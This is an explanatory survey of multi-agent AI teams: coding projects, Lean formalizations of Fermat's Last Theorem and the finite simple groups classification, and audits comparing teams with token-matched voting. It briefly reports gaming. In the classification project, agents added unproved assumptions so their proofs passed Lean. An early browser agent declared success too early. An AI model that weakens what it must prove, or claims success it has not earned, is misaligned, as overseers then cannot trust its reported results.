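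Lin began the browser project with one agent, which lost track of the work and repeatedly declared success too early. But that agent ran on Opus 4.5 with little more than a plan and reminders to keep going, while the later teams used GPT-5.2 and much better software. In the SQLite test, Lin also ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 "on their own", which may mean one model in every role rather than a single agent. Lin graded those runs only informally and drew no conclusions about their quality.

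Lin suspects that teams gain more from keeping each agent's context short than from working in parallel. Planners don't fill their context with code, and workers don't have to keep the whole project in theirs. If so, a single agent could get much of the same benefit by starting each task with a fresh context, as Anchan and Sen's analysis of handovers would predict.

### The dispute over delegation

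In June 2025, before these projects, Walden Yan of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, published "Don't Build Multi-Agents". Yan argued that reliability depends mainly on what each agent has in its context, and that splitting a task loses too much of that context. *Cognition / Devin*, a summary of the post, gives Yan's example of building a copy of the game Flappy Bird, where a worker that receives only a short description of its part may produce a background in the style of Super Mario. Yan therefore wanted agents to share the full record of their work, not only messages. A later interview, jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), compares the loss of context to a game of telephone.

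Anthropic seemed to take the opposite side when it reported that the team of agents in Claude Research, which searched for information and didn't write code, did much better than a single agent. The software company LangChain pointed out, in a post summarized by Plushcap, that reading is easier to do in parallel than writing. Two agents can read the same file without affecting each other, but they may make incompatible choices if they both edit it.

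CooperBench supports Yan's concern about hidden choices, such as the wrong default in Jinja. The compiler and browser projects suggest that agents don't always need one another's full history, as long as they can see and test the current code.

Cognition changed its position in April 2026, announcing that "the landscape is different" and that Devin now used several agents for a few specific purposes (Cognition, 2026). ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) describes three: a separate agent reviews the code, a small, fast model consults a larger one on hard questions, and a manager delegates parts of a large job. Yan still requires writing to stay "single-threaded", so other agents contribute advice and analysis but don't make competing changes.

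According to gu-log's summary, the reviewing agent starts with a clean context and finds about two bugs per proposed change, 58% of them severe. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that an agent writes better tests if it hasn't seen the code. But without a comparison, the figures don't show how many of these bugs the original agent would have found by checking its own work.

Anthropic's advice has become more cautious too. A later guide, also summarized by gu-log, recommends several agents when irrelevant material would fill one agent's context, when parts of the work can proceed in parallel, or when a part needs a specialist. So the two companies now largely agree on reviewers and on delegating separable work, but Cognition is stricter about which agents may change the code.

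### Helper agents in coding products

Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026) describes a main Devin session that divides a large task and assigns the parts to other Devins. Each works in its own virtual machine, with a command line and a browser, and can test its changes before reporting back. The main session monitors progress, resolves conflicts and combines the results. The other Devins write code at the same time, so the single-threaded rule can apply only to the final version.

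Other coding tools use helpers more modestly. Zhang and colleagues, citing documentation from Anthropic and OpenAI, say these helpers work in their own contexts and return summaries to the main agent. For example, a helper can search a large code base and report only the relevant files, so the main agent's context doesn't fill up with everything the helper read.

Their November 2026 experiment with contradictory legal documents ran on the developer kits for two such tools, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Workers' reports often left out one or both of the conflicting figures. The experiment didn't involve code, but summaries of code can also lose important details. If one helper reports that a function returns a time but leaves out that it is in minutes, the main agent may combine it with another helper's code that expects seconds.

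## Many agents working on one proof

A formal proof is easier to divide among agents than a program, because a computer can check each piece separately. In August 2026, dozens of agents wrote the first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. In November, a team of 1,000 agents repeated this in 28.7 hours, but it used a newer model and started with some of the earlier work. On much shorter proofs, a single agent in a simple loop has matched or beaten more elaborate systems.

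### How a proof divides

To prove a theorem in Lean, an agent writes the statement in code, followed by a proof, and Lean checks every step. The agent can also write `sorry` in place of the proof. Other proofs can then use the statement, though somebody still has to prove it.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, illustrate this with Hao Huang's 2019 proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture. Take the $2^n$ corners of an $n$-dimensional cube and select more than half of them. The theorem states that some selected corner has at least $\sqrt{n}$ selected neighbours. The proof rests on three lemmas:

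1. A certain matrix has a row and a column for each corner, with entries of 1 or −1 for neighbours and 0 otherwise. Half of its $2^n$ eigenvalues are $\sqrt{n}$ and half are $-\sqrt{n}$.
2. If you keep only $m$ rows of a symmetric $N\times N$ matrix and the matching columns, the largest eigenvalue of what remains is at least the $(N-m+1)$th largest eigenvalue of the original.
3. In any graph, some corner has at least as many neighbours as the largest eigenvalue of such a matrix.

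In the smallest case, $m=2^{n-1}+1$ corners are selected. The second lemma then refers to the eigenvalue in position $2^n-(2^{n-1}+1)+1=2^{n-1}$, which is the last one equal to $\sqrt{n}$. So the selected part of the matrix has an eigenvalue of at least $\sqrt{n}$, and by the third lemma some corner has at least $\sqrt{n}$ neighbours.

Three agents can prove the lemmas while a fourth writes this last step, and none needs to know how the others' proofs work. In Anchan and Sen's terms, the handover adds almost no overhead. A software test suite can miss faults, but Lean rejects a wrong proof before another agent builds on it, so $b$ in the test filter formula is close to zero.

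The chance that Lean accepts a false proof isn't exactly zero, because Lean can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in every stable version up to 4.33.1 that made Lean accept a very short bogus proof of the theorem.

A more common problem is a statement that doesn't mean what its author intended. Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of proved statements were faithful to the original mathematics. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) report that their theorem-proving agent disproved a formal version of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous theorem, because that version lacked a hypothesis.

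### The Prove2Me graph

Chen and colleagues give two reasons why letting many agents fill in the `sorry` gaps in one set of files doesn't scale. A change to one lemma forces Lean to recompile everything that depends on it, and agents that edit the same files get in each other's way.

The Prove2Me platform keeps each statement in a separate file from its proof, and nobody can edit a statement after publication. An agent can split a hard theorem by submitting a "proof-sketch", which proves the theorem from other statements. Any of those statements that lack a proof become new tasks. Prove2Me records the dependencies in a graph and marks the theorem as proved once every statement it depends on has a proof.

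The graph gives agents a reliable list of the remaining work. Each statement also has a plain-language description, so an agent can search for a result that has already been proved before trying to prove it.

People check the final theorem, its definitions and a list of milestones before work begins. They don't check the lemmas that agents add later, because a badly chosen lemma can waste effort but can't make Lean accept a false result. Agents can also submit disproofs. In the Sensitivity Conjecture project, one agent relied on a lemma that another agent then disproved. The first agent added the missing boundary condition, and the corrected lemma completed that part of the proof.

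### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ for any $n>2$. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995 that relied on much earlier work. A Lean version has to spell out every step, including many results that nobody had formalized. Kevin Buzzard's group at Imperial College London has been working on one since 2024, with funding until 2029.

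Anthropic's agents formalized a known, simplified version of Wiles's argument rather than discovering a new proof. Their first attempts failed because, according to Anthropic, they made some early progress but then lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, although about 7% of the final proof's lines, excluding boilerplate, came from the failed attempts.

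DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University lab behind Prove2Me, argues that a proof of this size is too large for any single agent. The failed attempts also used several agents, so they don't establish that, but they suggest that a team needs a reliable record of what it has finished and what is left.

The successful run described in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* lasted from August 7 to August 17. The agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth, and the complete proof uses 29,511. Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher whose Columbia group built Prove2Me, occasionally told the agents what to prioritize. The only mathematics people wrote for the run was the one-line statement of the goal, though the agents also adapted 106 files from two earlier human projects.

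The agents' time estimates were sometimes far too long. On the fifth morning, their plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem, a major ingredient of the proof, but they finished it that evening. One agent had expected another step to take weeks, but on the tenth day a second agent completed it in just over two hours, mainly because a proof the second agent had written days earlier already contained the hard part.

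Before working on a statement, agents usually checked that it was true. Lean would never accept a proof of a false statement, but an agent could spend hours looking for one. On the ninth day, the team found and corrected a false statement, then proved everything in that branch, all within three hours. On the last day, a reviewing agent relied on a general argument and approved a false lemma. Another agent found a counterexample by computing a case.

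Prove2Me checks each proof only against the statements it relies on directly, so Anthropic also compiled the whole proof as a single project. It then ran two outside checkers, including an independent reimplementation of Lean's core, which helps guard against bugs in Lean itself.

Working in separate files also produced a lot of repetition. The proof has 13 million lines, over five times as many as Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. According to Claude's own assessment, about two in five theorem statements in the proof files match a statement in another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in over 300 files. Compiling the proof takes almost six hours on 96 processor cores.

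### The same theorem with 1,000 agents

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and four colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's second run, which used neither Prove2Me nor a researcher's guidance. The team had one lead and 999 helpers. The researchers told the lead to split the problem and assign the parts, and told the helpers to ask the lead if a task was unclear. The software sent the lead 19 reminders of how much time was left.

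Each agent had its own virtual machine, with Lean, a command line and no internet access. Agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. They submitted proofs through Git to a shared repository, where an automatic grader checked them. The researchers needed separate machines because they had to stop or restart more than half of their 100-agent runs on one shared machine when it ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

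The database did much the same job as the Prove2Me graph. So agents seem to need a shared record of the project, but it doesn't have to be specialized, at least with this model.

| | August run | November run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Model | Internal model similar to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Starting material | The final statement, Mathlib and two earlier human projects | 60 statements with their definitions, a one-sentence outline, 47 proved lemmas and Mathlib |
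| Coordination | Prove2Me and occasional human guidance | Lead agent, database and Git |
| Elapsed time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Length of proof | 13 million lines | About 1.9 million lines |

The November run, with 1,000 agents, was about nine times faster than the August run, which used dozens. It was faster because the November team wrote about 70 million tokens an hour, three times the August team's 23 million, and needed a third as many tokens.

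The newer model and the starting material probably each explain part of that saving. The 60 statements included 59 intermediate milestones, so the November team started with a workable division of the proof, which the August team had to find for itself. The 47 lemmas came from the August proof, and ready-made definitions also saved work. Neither total includes the failed attempts before August 7.

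The November proof was also much shorter than the August one. About 2.5 million lines of the August proof were boilerplate, and about a fifth of the lines in its proof files were copies. Removing both would still leave around 8 million lines, four times as many as in the November proof, so less repetition alone can't explain the difference.

The November run may well have used more agent-hours than the August run. Its 1,000 agents ran for 28.7 hours, which is 28,700 agent-hours. The August team would have needed 109 agents working around the clock to match that, and "dozens" presumably means fewer. The November agents wrote only about 70,000 tokens per agent-hour, compared with about 450,000 for the August agents if that team averaged 50. Many of the 1,000 agents were probably waiting much of the time, either for Lean or for a task they could start.

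These token counts cover only what the agents wrote. Reading could add substantially to the total for a team of 1,000 in which every agent has to follow the project's notes. A fair test of team size would give the same model the same 60 statements and vary only the number of agents.

Chen and colleagues list some much smaller teams, which show that the number of agents alone is a poor guide to how much a team can produce. A swarm of 30,000 agents running Claude Opus 4.5 had formalized a textbook on algebraic combinatorics in 130,000 lines, for about $100,000. On Prove2Me, six agents formalized a textbook on bandit algorithms, a topic in machine learning, in 151,000 lines. They used newer models and two consumer subscriptions costing about $400 in total. The swarm took seven days and the small team took 13. Chen and colleagues point out that the books, models and software all differed, and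 that subscription prices aren't comparable with metered ones. Still, a project of that size clearly didn't need 30,000 agents.

### The classification of finite simple groups

The company Axiom Math used dozens of agents on an even larger theorem, the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a mathematical description of symmetry, and finite simple groups are the basic units from which all finite groups are built. The theorem lists them all: the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups, 16 infinite families of another type, and 26 exceptions. More than 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages.

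*数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes how the project worked. Axiom began with a plan of 108 milestones and about 380 tasks, which agents claimed on GitHub. Some agents split up theorems, while others searched for existing results, wrote proofs, reviewed statements or combined the code. An agent that needed an unproved result could pass it to another as a new task. Mathematicians helped with the main obstacles, and engineers kept the system running.

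The agents finished in 24 days, with about 43.1 million lines of Lean. Around 1.2 million of those came from an earlier project on the same theorem.

Early on, agents often made statements easier to prove by adding unproved assumptions. Lean accepted these proofs because they were valid under the assumptions. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that depended on such results. Checking also slowed as the code grew, so engineers let agents reuse one another's compiled files.

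Progress almost stopped on October 13, when dozens of agents kept writing proofs but the team completed only one of its larger tasks. The remaining problems contained so many smaller ones that it was hard to tell how far each new proof advanced the main goal. Adding agents would probably not have helped, since the existing ones already had plenty of proofs to write. Axiom divided the work into smaller tasks and required agents to explain how their results would combine into the needed theorem.

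The project also found 34 discrepancies in the published mathematics that needed attention. The most serious was in a 1986 paper by John Walter. Agents found a counterexample to one of its steps, though not to its conclusion. The team devised a new argument that avoided the faulty step, with advice from two experts on group theory, and the agents proved a new theorem as part of this work. Axiom's mathematicians later found a shorter argument that didn't need the theorem.

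### Looking for a new proof

The agents working on Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification had a rough outline of what to prove, but OpenAI's agents had none for the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether their solutions always stay smooth. OpenAI's agents proved that they don't, by showing that a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach infinite speed in a finite time.

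OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) outlines how the company organized its agents. They worked in groups and could communicate only within their own group. Some groups tried to prove that solutions stay smooth, while others tried to prove the opposite. Agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

Nearly 100 agents first solved an easier problem, in which the fluid has no viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used its coding agent Codex to collect each group's best ideas and pass them to the others. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Dan Roberts compared this to "a bumblebee cross-pollinating across different groups".

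The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. It reached the result about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. Writing and checking the Lean version with GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours. Since the formal proof came last, the agents apparently didn't rely on a graph of Lean-checked lemmas, unlike in the Fermat proof.

OpenAI reports 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens for its work on Navier–Stokes, and 300 billion tokens for all the problems it tried. Willison calculates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which makes the Navier–Stokes share about $6.5 million. OpenAI used a stronger internal model, so its actual cost may be quite different. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

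According to Scientific American and OpenAI's own account, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI adopted a method from his unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge after hearing of their progress, but OpenAI denies having seen any of that work.

It is hard to say how much the 10,000 agents contributed, because OpenAI also switched to a further-trained version of its model during the project and prompted the agents with the solution to the easier problem. The outline of the method suggests a use for teams that the Fermat runs didn't need. When nobody knows which approach will work, separate groups can pursue incompatible ones without influencing each other too early, then share ideas later to benefit from each other's partial results.

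The Station, a research environment for AI agents, has no coordinator. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes a typical group of six agents with different models and contexts. At each time step, every agent receives an update and responds. Agents choose their own research directions, run experiments and publish papers, which the others can read and build on.

These papers let later agents reuse earlier results, as the Prove2Me library does. But the Station is also used for open-ended questions, where researchers have to judge whether a result is valuable. Without a check as reliable as Lean, an error in one paper can spread to the work that builds on it.

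### A simple loop for hard problems

In May 2026, Tsoukalas and colleagues compared a simple approach to formal proof search with an elaborate one. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus had proved results on nine open questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars each.

The full system described in *OEIS Open* (2026) keeps a shared collection of incomplete proofs. An agent takes one, revises it over several turns using Lean's error messages, and can send individual gaps to AlphaProof, a specialized program that searches for proofs step by step. All agents share a record of AlphaProof's results. The search ends when a proof has no gaps left and passes the final check.

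The basic version has none of these shared components. Each agent works independently, writing part of a proof, compiling it, reading the errors and trying again. *DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus Solves 9 Open Erdős Problems Using Formal Verification* (2026) reports that the basic version also solved all nine Erdős problems, but it cost more on the hardest problems. The comparison included only problems the full system had already solved, which if anything favored the full system.

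Moalla and colleagues, at Meta, then showed that a better simple agent could remove much of the cost disadvantage. Their system, h1, runs one agent until Lean accepts its proof or the money runs out. Periodically, a model summarizes the work so far and the agent continues with a fresh context. With the same language model, h1 did better than the full AlphaProof Nexus on both cost and success on five of the Erdős problems. A single long attempt also beat three attempts by the basic version, at a lower average cost per success. But all of h1's attempts at Erdős problem 125 failed, so a simple loop isn't always enough.

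Moalla and colleagues attribute much of h1's performance to how efficiently it uses Lean. The agent edits small parts of a proof instead of rewriting it, and receives errors and remaining goals after every change. The earlier difference in cost on the hardest problems may therefore have come partly from the basic agent's tools, not only from its lack of a shared search.

They also compared h1 with Goedel-Architect, which plans a proof as a graph of lemmas and assigns them to separate agents. Both used DeepSeek V4 Flash on 672 university competition problems. h1 solved 598 with one attempt per problem, at an average cost of $1.08. Goedel-Architect solved 597 with four attempts and a proof in ordinary language to start from, at an estimated $1.47. The scores are effectively equal, so assigning lemmas to different agents brought no visible benefit on problems of this size.

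The Fermat proofs are far larger than any that Lean accepted from h1. The November proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has nearly two million lines, while h1's longest accepted proof has 7,124. As with the C compiler, one agent could in principle do the same work in sequence, but at 100 tokens a second it would need almost eight months to write the 2 billion tokens that the team of 1,000 wrote in a little over a day.

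## Comparisons with one agent at equal cost

A team makes many model calls to produce one answer, so beating a single answer from the same model is weak evidence that teamwork helps. In a November 2026 audit, 43% of teams' wins over a single answer disappeared when the single model could make several attempts and vote. Software that designs teams automatically also did worse than a vote on most tasks, often at a higher cost. The clearest exception is a team that people designed for one financial task, which did far better than a vote and cost about 16% more.

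### What a debate costs in single answers

Suppose $K$ agents debate for $T$ rounds. Each agent makes one call per round, so the debate takes $KT$ calls. From the second round on, each agent also reads the other $K-1$ answers from the previous round. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates how many independent answers from one model would use the same number of tokens.

If the prompt has $c$ tokens and an answer has $\ell$, one independent answer uses $c+\ell$ tokens. The debate uses $KT(c+\ell)$ tokens for its calls and another $(T-1)K(K-1)\ell$ for reading other agents' answers. Dividing the total by $c+\ell$ gives the equivalent number of independent answers:

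$$k=KT+(T-1)K(K-1)\,r,\qquad r=\frac{\ell}{c+\ell}.$$

With five agents, three rounds and answers as long as the prompt ($r=0.5$), this is $15+2\times5\times4\times0.5=35$, so a fair vote would use 35 answers instead of five. If agents reread every message from all earlier rounds, including their own, the number rises to about 53. Even a small debate with three agents and two rounds should be compared with a vote among nine answers, but Du and colleagues compared theirs with a vote among three.

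The result depends heavily on $r$. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own debate on MMLU-Pro, with five agents and three rounds, used as many tokens as 22 independent answers, which gives an $r$ of about 0.18.

The formula also assumes that answers stay the same length however much the agents communicate. *Codebook Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that teams with fewer links between agents tended to use more tokens (a correlation of about −0.4), because agents that communicated less wrote longer answers. Counting the tokens is therefore safer than estimating them from the topology.

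### Separating extra attempts from coordination

A team's gain over one answer has two parts. If $p_{\text{one}}$ is the accuracy of one answer, $p_{\text{team}}$ that of the team and $p_{\text{vote}}$ that of a vote with the same token budget as the team, then

$$p_{\text{team}}-p_{\text{one}}=\left(p_{\text{vote}}-p_{\text{one}}\right)+\left(p_{\text{team}}-p_{\text{vote}}\right).$$

Debate's gain over a single answer can be split into a part from extra attempts and a part from coordination. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's MMLU-Pro test, one greedy answer was right 40.8% of the time, and debate scored 15.9 points higher. A vote over repeated attempts scored 17.3 points higher than the greedy answer, so extra attempts account for 17.3 points of debate's gain and coordination for −1.4. The 95% interval for the coordination part runs from −6.5 to 3.5 points, so a small benefit remains possible.

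Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a placebo debate, in which each agent read answers to a different question. It scored 55.0%, 1.7 points below the real debate, so most of the apparent gain remained without relevant answers to read.

A single agent might use its tokens better by reasoning for longer or testing its work than by voting, so $p_{\text{team}}-p_{\text{vote}}$ may overstate what coordination adds. A vote that matches a team with no more tokens shows that the team has no advantage at that number of tokens. But if a team beats a vote that used fewer tokens, a larger vote might still have matched it.

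### The audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied this reasoning to 516 team configurations from nine published studies, including those by Tran and Kiela, Choi and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues. The audit sorts the comparisons into four categories by what the single agent could do. Some configurations appear in more than one category.

| Category | Single-agent baseline | Comparisons | Team's average lead |
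|---|---|---|---|
| A | One greedy answer | 358 | −3.2 points |
| B | Several answers combined, with no check that costs match | 360 | −5.1 points |
| C | The same limit on a resource, such as thinking tokens or steps | 114 | −1.2 points |
| D | Accuracy measured over a range of budgets and read off at a similar cost | 2 | +2.0 points |

Across categories B and C, teams scored 4.2 points below the baseline on average and failed to beat it in 74% of comparisons. The average deficit was 5.5 points on mathematics and 7.5 points on software and command-line tasks, though the second figure comes from only 35 comparisons. Teams also scored lower on average than a single greedy answer, so many of these designs lowered scores even when the baseline got no extra attempts.

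Five of the studies compared the same teams with both a greedy answer and repeated sampling. The team beat the greedy answer in 123 of 318 cases, but in 53 of those 123 it failed to beat repeated sampling. The team's lead over the greedy answer was larger than chance would easily explain in only 15 of those 53 cases.

Some teams beat the stronger baselines. In 35 of the 474 comparisons in categories B and C, the team led by more than about two standard errors. If teams and baselines were equally good, chance would produce about 12 such leads. Teams trailed by that much in 171 comparisons.

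Among studies that compared multi-agent methods with repeated sampling or a single agent on a matched budget, only the one by Wunderlich and colleagues found an average gain. It tested Llama-3.1-70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions. Debate scored 70.0% and Mixture-of-Agents 71.4%, compared with 68.7% for a vote over ten answers at roughly the same cost. The gain may depend on the model, since Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that Mixture-of-Agents did clearly worse than a vote with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

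The audit can't show how often teams help in general, because its studies are not a random sample. Six of the nine were sceptical tests of multi-agent claims. One study supplied 180 of the 516 configurations, and leaving it out reduces the average deficit from 4.2 to 2.9 points. In that study, AgentVerse with Llama-3.1-8B scored between 5% and 25% on six benchmarks where the model alone scored between 40% and 86%. A gap that large suggests the small model couldn't operate the framework at all.

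The studies also differ a lot. For a baseline accuracy of 50%, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's statistical model implies that the average in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from 13 points behind to 3 points ahead. Only 62 of the 474 comparisons involve software repair, command-line work or web research, so the audit provides little evidence about long projects such as the C compiler, where agents work in separate contexts for days.

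### Software that designs teams

A person chose the roles and the topology in most of the systems described so far. Newer systems search for a design automatically:

- **ADAS** has one agent write the code for a new team, then runs that team on a set of practice problems. It saves the code and the score in an archive, which the agent consults before writing the next design. By default it does this 30 times.
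- **AFlow** also represents a team as code, but changes existing designs step by step. It picks a promising version, has a model modify it, and scores the result on practice problems. This is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which spends more time on branches that have scored well.
- **MAS-Zero** needs no practice problems because it designs a team for each question. It first tries one answer, a vote, a loop of self-criticism and a debate. A model then proposes a new arrangement in each of five further rounds, and a verifier chooses among the nine resulting answers.

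A search over team designs can include voting as one of its options, so in principle it should do at least as well as a vote. It also uses tokens on designs it later discards, and results that count only the final team's tokens exclude those tokens.

### Six automatic designers against a vote

Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, compared six automatic systems with a vote over five answers. Besides ADAS, AFlow and MAS-Zero, they tested DyLAN, which ranks agents and keeps the best, and MaAS and MAS-Orchestra, which train a controller to choose methods for each question. The table shows the results with GPT-5. HLE-Maths contains the mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and BrowseComp-Plus contains research questions about a fixed collection of over 100,000 documents. The costs include the cost of searching for a design.

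| System | HLE-Maths | Cost | SWE-Bench Lite | Cost | BrowseComp-Plus | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 29.9% | $34 | 43.9% | $15 | 83.3% | $13 |
| Vote over five answers | 33.9% | $116 | 57.1% | $286 | 83.9% | $67 |
| DyLAN | 35.5% | $115 | 56.0% | $227 | 76.2% | $46 |
| MaAS | 35.3% | $221 | 32.7% | $95 | 81.6% | $126 |
| MAS-Orchestra | 37.6% | $147 | 41.8% | $84 | 77.9% | $87 |
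| ADAS | 34.6% | $847 | 27.2% | $125 | 67.6% | $650 |
| AFlow | 32.7% | $785 | 39.1% | $998 | 75.8% | $190 |
| MAS-Zero | 38.2% | $1,288 | 45.5% | $998 | 71.6% | $1,370 |

On BrowseComp-Plus, all six systems did worse than one ordinary answer per question, which cost $13 for the whole test. None beat the vote on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Across all models and tasks, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that teams averaged 0.7 points below one answer and 4.1 points below the vote.

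The median team cost 1.6 times as much as the vote and 8.1 times as much as one answer. Some teams cost ten times as much as the vote, as Jwalapuram and colleagues emphasize.

Elaborate multi-agent designs didn't make up for a weaker model. With GPT-4o, MAS-Zero scored 61.9% on BrowseComp-Plus at a cost of $2,676. GPT-5, answering each question once, scored 21 points higher for less than 0.5% of that cost.

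HLE-Maths is the main exception. With GPT-5, five of the six systems beat the vote, the largest lead being MAS-Zero's 4.3 points. That is about seven of the 168 questions, and MAS-Zero cost 11 times as much as the vote. The best result came with Gemini 2.5 Pro, when MaAS scored 34.5% for $249 and the vote scored 26.2% for $244. The costs were nearly equal, and the lead is slightly larger than chance would easily explain. But it comes from a single run, and among more than 100 comparisons, a few leads this large would appear by luck.

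No team beat the vote with GPT-4o, which answered under 5% of these questions correctly. Jwalapuram and colleagues suggest that coordination helps only once the model is fairly capable.

However, the baselines have an advantage. The published scores for both one answer and the vote are the best of several measurements. If six measurements differ only by chance, the best is on average about 1.3 standard deviations above their mean. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi estimates that this bias could be about as large as the teams' 4.1-point deficit. The automatic designers also ran with mostly default settings, and some had shorter searches than usual; ADAS got only five rounds for SWE-Bench Lite with GPT-5.

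### What the designers produced

The teams often amounted to a vote. Jwalapuram and colleagues examined 14 final designs from AFlow, and half of them ran the same prompt three times and combined the answers. In *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration*, Liu and Xiong (2026) report that with a 7-billion-parameter model, AFlow's design used almost exactly as many tokens as one plain call on four of their five benchmarks and was no more accurate. The search had therefore probably settled on a single call.

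With GPT-5, DyLAN's agents all agreed immediately on over 90% of questions, which left them nothing to discuss. Replacing DyLAN's expert roles with identical assistants raised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond from 53.4% to 54.4%.

With GPT-4o, MAS-Zero's verifier selected the first candidate, a single ordinary answer, more than 45% of the time. It selected answers from the five redesign rounds less than 15% of the time in total, although all five rounds added to the cost of every question.

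ADAS's scores on practice problems often peaked early and then fell. Its developers had reported steady improvement on another benchmark, but they confirmed to Jwalapuram and colleagues that they had scored every candidate on the actual test questions. Picking the best of many candidates this way overstates a search's performance, just as picking the best of several measurements overstates a baseline's performance.

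### Voting on code

A plain vote doesn't work for code, so the SWE-Bench Lite baseline needed another way to choose a patch, which Jwalapuram and colleagues don't describe. The details matter because the vote raised GPT-5's score from 43.9% to 57.1%, but added only two points to GPT-4o's and lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by about two.

One possible rule counts a problem as solved if at least three of its five patches pass the hidden tests. This rule would raise the score most if GPT-5 solved some problems about 73% of the time and the rest never. At least three of five independent attempts would then succeed on 87% of the solvable problems, which raises the overall score by a factor of 1.2, from 43.9% to about 52.6%. That maximum is below 57.1%, so this rule probably can't explain a score that high.

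The cost is also odd, because five answers should cost about five times as much as one, but this vote cost 19 times as much. Perhaps a model compared the patches, or the system ran tests to choose among them. Either would be a reasonable use of one agent's budget, but it would be more than a vote, and the teams should have had the same help. If the hidden tests guided the choice, the baseline's score would be close to pass@5, which no real user could achieve.

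Most of the conclusions from SWE-Bench Lite don't depend on this. Four of the six systems scored below one ordinary answer from GPT-5, and MAS-Zero beat it by only 1.6 points at 67 times the cost. The conclusion could change only for DyLAN, which scored 12 points higher than one answer and about a point lower than the vote, but cost somewhat less than the vote.

### A team designed by people

Jwalapuram and colleagues also built a task that should suit a team. Each problem gives 30 days of share prices for several companies and a list of trades by two to six investors, and asks which investor could have reached a given profit first, or last. An agent has to find each investor's trades, calculate the profit so far, work out the price that would reach the target, find the dates with such a price and compare the investors. The work for each investor is independent of the others until the final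 comparison.

In their hand-designed team, one agent turns the question into a structured list of investors and targets. For each investor, a second agent extracts the relevant trades and prices, and a third does the calculations with only those extracts in its context. A Python program starts the work on all investors at once, passes results from one agent to the next and picks the winner.

| Model | Vote over five answers | Cost | Hand-designed team | Cost |
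|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.1% | $170 | 22.6% | $245 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1% | $15 | 36.1% | $5 |
| GPT-5 | 57.0% | $478 | 96.5% | $555 |

The 39.5-point gain with GPT-5 on 588 problems is far too large to be chance, and the extra cost is small. With GPT-OSS-120B, the team scored higher and cost less. The best design found by automatic search reached about 63% with GPT-5 for $910, so the search missed a good division of the work that people could write by hand.

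The result doesn't separate the effect of using several agents from the effect of the rest of the design. The researchers knew how the problems were constructed and gave the agents the right steps, while the voting model had to work them out. Python also handled the final comparison, which a model can get wrong. A fairer test would give one agent the same steps and a code runner, and let it deal with the investors one at a time. GPT-4o gained almost nothing because it kept making mistakes in retrieval and calculation, which a better division of the work couldn't fix.

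### Results in favour of learned teams

Some newer papers report that designed teams beat a vote. Yu and colleagues tested many systems with GPT-4o-mini on six mathematics and coding benchmarks. A vote averaged 78.9%, AFlow 80.8%, MaAS 81.6% and their own system 84.6%, while ADAS came last with 76.0%. They don't list each system's cost alongside these scores, so the gains over the vote could come from extra computation.

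Liu and Xiong do report token use. They use reinforcement learning to train an orchestrator to choose which agent to call next and which earlier outputs that agent may read. Ordinary training credits each decision separately, so it can miss decisions that help only in combination. For example, an agent that tests and repairs code is useless until another agent has written some. Their method therefore also credits pairs of decisions. They hid each benchmark problem among 30 to 90 others to make the inputs longer.

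| Long-input benchmark | Vote over five answers | Tokens per problem | Learned team | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 74.2% | 26,900 | 81.8% | 25,100 |
| MATH | 19.8% | 39,300 | 48.6% | 50,800 |
| DROP (reading) | 67.4% | 56,500 | 74.2% | 46,000 |
| MBPP | 71.8% | 48,500 | 80.9% | 33,100 |
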